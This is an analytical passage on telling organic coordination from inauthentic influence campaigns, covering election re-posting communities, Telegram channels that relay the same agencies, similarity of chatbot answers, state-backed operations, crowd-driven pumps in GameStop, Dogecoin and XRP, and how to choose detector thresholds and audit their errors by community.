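As the gun-violence app that Pacheco and colleagues came across shows, a flag can be correct about coordination without being evidence of deception.

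Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021), in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, encountered this problem in tweets about the 2019 UK general election. They took the 10,782 accounts that re-posted most, linked those that re-posted the same messages, and found seven communities. The most tightly coordinated community was 101 protesters against the "loan charge", a retrospective tax. Another, with 296 accounts, campaigned against a change to women's state pension age.

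To separate harmless groups from harmful ones, Hristakieva and colleagues ran the tweets through a program that recognises propaganda. The tax protesters scored lowest, and among the pension campaigners, the most coordinated members scored lower than the rest. The researchers concluded that both groups were authentic and harmless.

The same method cast suspicion on 2,258 accounts that supported tactical voting against the Conservatives, because their most coordinated members scored higher for propaganda. The tweets quoted in the paper look like ordinary electioneering. They include appeals to register to vote and to vote Labour for green jobs, along with some rude remarks about Boris Johnson. The program that assigned the scores was trained on news articles labelled by outlet, so it may have been reacting to a partisan tone. Judging groups by tone risks flagging activists only when they are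 angry.

Form letters trigger the wording signal instead. They can usually be traced to a template on a public website or to an organisation willing to say that it sent the appeal, and a secretive operator would avoid leaving either. An investigator can also ask signatories whether they sent the letters. If 30 chosen at random all say yes, the share of forgeries is probably below 10%, since a higher share would produce 30 confirmations less than 5% of the time. This works only if people answer, and in the Californian gas-heater case just five of 172 did.

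Fan communities, which Hristakieva and colleagues also give as an example of harmless coordination, can trigger the network and timing signals together. Fans post often, re-post the same few accounts and respond within minutes of an announcement. Years of posts and conversations about the same singer or team would be evidence that a community is harmless, as would a visible way for newcomers to join. An operator can buy old accounts, though, so a long history is only moderate evidence.

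### Channels that relay the same agencies

Channels that copy the same news agencies can trigger timing signals as well as the content signals that misled *TeleTwin*'s detectors. Among the real Telegram channels in that study, half of forwarded posts went out within about two hours of the original and a tenth within about two minutes. A rule that flags posts forwarded within two minutes would therefore catch a fair amount of ordinary forwarding.

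When many channels repeat the same claim, the investigator should look for a common source. If 20 channels repeat a claim soon after a news agency published it, and they also carry most of the agency's other stories, they most likely copied it from the agency. The match is more suspicious if they share that claim and little else.

Channels that a campaign has persuaded are harder to rule out as members, because they believe its claims and repeat them. *TeleTwin* suggests telling the two apart by account history, position in the network over time and the direction of influence. A persuaded channel should repeat a claim only after the campaign has reached it, whereas a member may publish it from the start.

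### Honest users of the same AI model

Two strangers who each ask a chatbot to draft an objection may get comments as similar as two of the operator's. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) measured how similar AI answers are. They gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 downloadable models, collected 50 answers per model to each prompt, and compared them with answers from about three people per prompt.

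| Source of two answers to the same prompt | Similarity of meaning | Overlap in four-character sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| Different models | 0.750 | Not reported |
| Different people | 0.657 | 0.133 |

The last column doesn't use sentence embeddings, so the embedding model doesn't explain the effect. The effect also remained when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters. Switching models restored some variety, but in all of the 13 languages except Basque, answers from different models were still more alike than answers from different people.

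These results fit those of *Artificial Hivemind*, which found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models but had no human answers to compare them with. A human baseline matters because Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas. In the new data, the raw similarity between different models is 0.750, but this is only 0.093 above the figure for people.

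All these experiments gave every model the same prompt. Real commenters would phrase their own requests and mention their own farms, so their comments should be less alike. The scores also can't be compared directly with *TeleTwin*'s threshold of 0.85, because *TeleTwin* used a different embedding model.

AI also makes a shared unusual idea weaker evidence of a common source. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, a familiar comparison, but 16% offered a pickpocket, in some cases as one of several suggestions. An official who found the pickpocket metaphor in two comments might well suspect a single author. A shared idea is good evidence of a common source only if it is rare among chatbots' answers as well as people's.

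An investigator can build a suitable null model by asking several chatbots, with varied prompts, to object to the same draft rule. Suppose 500 people comment on that rule and 75 use the same chatbot. Their comments form 2,775 pairs written by one model, while five accounts run by one operator form only ten. The investigator is unlikely to identify those ten from content alone. Network and timing signals are more useful, because honest users of a chatbot have no reason to keep choosing the same consultations or posting at the same times.

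### An alliance that vanished beside ordinary accounts

In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed campaigns. They reported strategic interaction among thirteen states, including between Russia and Iran and between Cuba and Venezuela.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, returned to the question with something the earlier study lacked, a set of ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They covered 26 campaigns from 16 countries. For replies, they gave each account a score for its interest in another country's campaign:

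score = (replies to that campaign / all the account's replies) × (replies to that campaign / the campaign's posts)

An account that sends five of its 20 replies to a campaign with 100 posts scores 5/20 × 5/100 = 0.0125. If it had sent 2,000 replies in all, the same five would score only 0.000125. The researchers scored re-posts the same way, and measured similarity in shared links, hashtags, re-posts and wording. They then tested whether the campaign accounts tended to score higher than the ordinary ones.

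None of the 197 tests was significant. Qatar and the joint Egypt–UAE campaign had looked connected when the researchers added up all their interactions, but the p-values were 0.49 for re-posts and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value reported for any pair was 0.39. If campaign accounts and ordinary accounts had behaved alike, about ten of the 197 p-values should have fallen below 0.05 by chance. None came close, which suggests that the ordinary accounts were, if anything, more connected across borders than the campaign accounts.

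Pantè and colleagues' results don't rule out cooperation between states. Their test compares whole groups, so it could miss a few dozen cooperating accounts among thousands. They also chose the ordinary accounts by hashtag, which may have made the comparison too broad or too narrow. But a claim of an alliance needs evidence that ordinary accounts don't also produce, and the earlier study had not checked ordinary accounts.

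### Crowd pumps

In a crowd pump, many people act together in public. La Morgia and colleagues reconstructed three such pumps that began in January 2021.

Users of the Reddit forum r/wallstreetbets bought shares in GameStop, a struggling video-game retailer, at first because they thought the shares were undervalued. Later, many bought in protest against hedge funds that had bet that the price would fall. The price rose from $17.25 on 4 January to $347.51 on 28 January.

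The next case was Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. A few Reddit users tried to schedule a joint purchase but attracted little interest. About five hours before their chosen time, another user posted one line proposing to make the coin "a thing", and the price rose by more than 800% in 24 hours. That user had written 854 posts on Reddit, only four of them about finance or cryptocurrency. La Morgia and colleagues could not explain why so many people followed.

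The third target, XRP, did have organisers. A Telegram group of 200,000 people agreed to buy at 13:30 UTC on 1 February, but members started buying days early and pushed the price up by 56%. At 13:30, the group couldn't raise the price any further.

Everybody knew the target in advance and organisers urged people to hold, unlike in an ordinary pump-and-dump. Prices took hours or days to peak. In early March, Dogecoin was still 500% above its old price and XRP was 100% above.

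The buying came in waves, so the researchers' 25-second detector would have missed it. They retrained it without the time-of-day features, widened the chunks of trading data to ten minutes, and ran it on Dogecoin and XRP from 1 January to 10 February. It raised nine alerts. One coincided with the Dogecoin post and another with the first rush in the XRP group. Others followed two tweets by Elon Musk, an actress's photo of herself in a Dogecoin T-shirt, and a decision by several exchanges to stop trading XRP. The detector flagged rushes of trading but not their causes, which the researchers had to find by searching the news.

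Moura and colleagues compared the timing of messages about 47 likely pumps and 73 price rises that lasted. The median message came 4.3 minutes before the price peaked for the pumps and 14.5 minutes after the peak for the lasting rises. This fits the idea that promoters drive a pump while ordinary discussion follows the market.

However, the two patterns overlap heavily. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions was 0.272, so if both kinds of message were equally common, a single cut-off on timing would classify at most 64% of messages correctly. Pumps took 14.6 minutes on average to reach their peak, so a message sent before the peak may also be a reaction to a price rise that people could already see. Moura and colleagues also say that one of the lasting rises, in a coin called BICO, could have been a crowd pump.

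### Whether open joint action is manipulation

Defenders of the GameStop buyers can point out that anyone could read the forum. The buyers risked their own money, and many meant to keep their shares. A boycott is an open agreement not to buy something, and few people call it manipulation. Union members who all write to the same minister are also acting together openly.

Joint buying can mislead people outside the group, such as the person who bought at $347 and saw only the price. Investors use a price partly as a summary of what many people separately think a company is worth, and joint buying distorts that summary even when the buyers coordinate openly. Early buyers also gain when everybody else agrees to hold. An operator with 50 accounts could hide in an open crowd and urge others to hold while selling.

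An openly organized letter campaign in a public consultation should not be counted as manipulation. Five hundred letters from a union show that 500 people cared enough to write, and an official who knows where the argument came from can treat it as one argument. The case for counting open coordination as manipulation is stronger in a market, because a buyer can't separate the crowd's effect from the rest of the price. In either setting, fake accounts inside an open movement are still deceptive, but finding them doesn't discredit the real people in it.

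### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A detector's threshold should depend on what will happen to the accounts it flags. Let *F* be the cost of acting against an organic account and *M* the cost of leaving one of the operator's accounts alone. If *q* is the probability that an account belongs to the operator, acting is worthwhile when

q > F / (F + M)

Suppose the official considers it nine times worse to exclude a citizen than to count a fake comment. The official should then exclude an account only if *q* is above 9/10. Asking someone to confirm a comment is a much smaller imposition. If missing a fake is 20 times worse than sending a needless request, sending one makes sense whenever *q* is above 1/21, or about 5%.

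The next table shows these harms for three invented settings of one detector. The unit in each harm column is either one fake comment counted or one needless request sent.

| Setting | Operator's accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Total cost of excluding them | Total cost of asking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 25 | 2 | 43 | 502 |
| Medium | 40 | 100 | 910 | 300 |
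| Loose | 48 | 1,650 | 14,852 | 1,690 |

For exclusion, only the strict setting is better than having no detector, and only slightly. For requests, the medium setting is best. The last column assumes that asking exposes every fake. An email would not do this, because an AI agent can answer it. The official would need a check that is harder to automate, and shouldn't treat a failure to reply as proof of a fake.

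The harm from missing fake comments also varies. Fifty fake comments hardly change a total of 10,000, but five could dominate a consultation that received eight. The rule also requires a real probability, which most detectors don't provide. To learn how likely an account with a given score is to be fake, the official would have to investigate a sample of accounts with that score and count how many are fake.

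### Who bears the errors

A low average error rate can hide a serious bias against one group. Suppose 950 of the organic accounts belong to members of a farming union, who share the same briefings, and the detector flags 55 of them along with 45 of the other 9,000. Its overall error rate is 1%, but it flags 5.8% of the union members and 0.5% of everyone else, which makes a union member almost 12 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

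If the official excludes the flagged accounts, the errors will also bias the consultation against the farmers, whereas random errors would at least affect all sides. *TeleTwin* therefore recommends auditing errors by community and warns against using any of its detectors without human review.

Such an audit needs enough accounts that are known to be genuine. If a detector flags none of 100 genuine beekeepers, its true error rate for beekeepers could still be as high as 3%. Somebody also has to decide who belongs to which community, which may mean recording people's politics. A more lenient threshold for a community whose members are often wrongly flagged would protect them, but an operator who learned of it could pose as a member.

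### Discounting arguments instead of excluding people

An official can reduce the operator's influence without deciding which accounts are fake. One way is to group the comments by argument and assess each argument once, so that forty copies of a claim about farm closures count no more than one.

At the medium setting, exclusion would silence 100 genuine people. If the official discounts repetition, their arguments stay in the record. For example, if a farmer mostly follows the union's template but adds that one field floods every winter, the official would still consider that fact because nobody else supplied it. Discounting is also harder to abuse. Under exclusion, an operator could imitate an opposing group to try to get its real members excluded.

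Software may put opposing comments on the same topic into one group, so a person should check the groups. Discounting can't show how many people a rule would affect. If the official applied the formula for correlated voices to all 140 flagged accounts, with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about nine. That may fairly measure how much independent evidence they offer about the farms, but it would greatly undercount 100 real farmers. The official could assess each argument once and separately estimate the number of people affected from a survey or a farm register, which the operator's accounts can't inflate.
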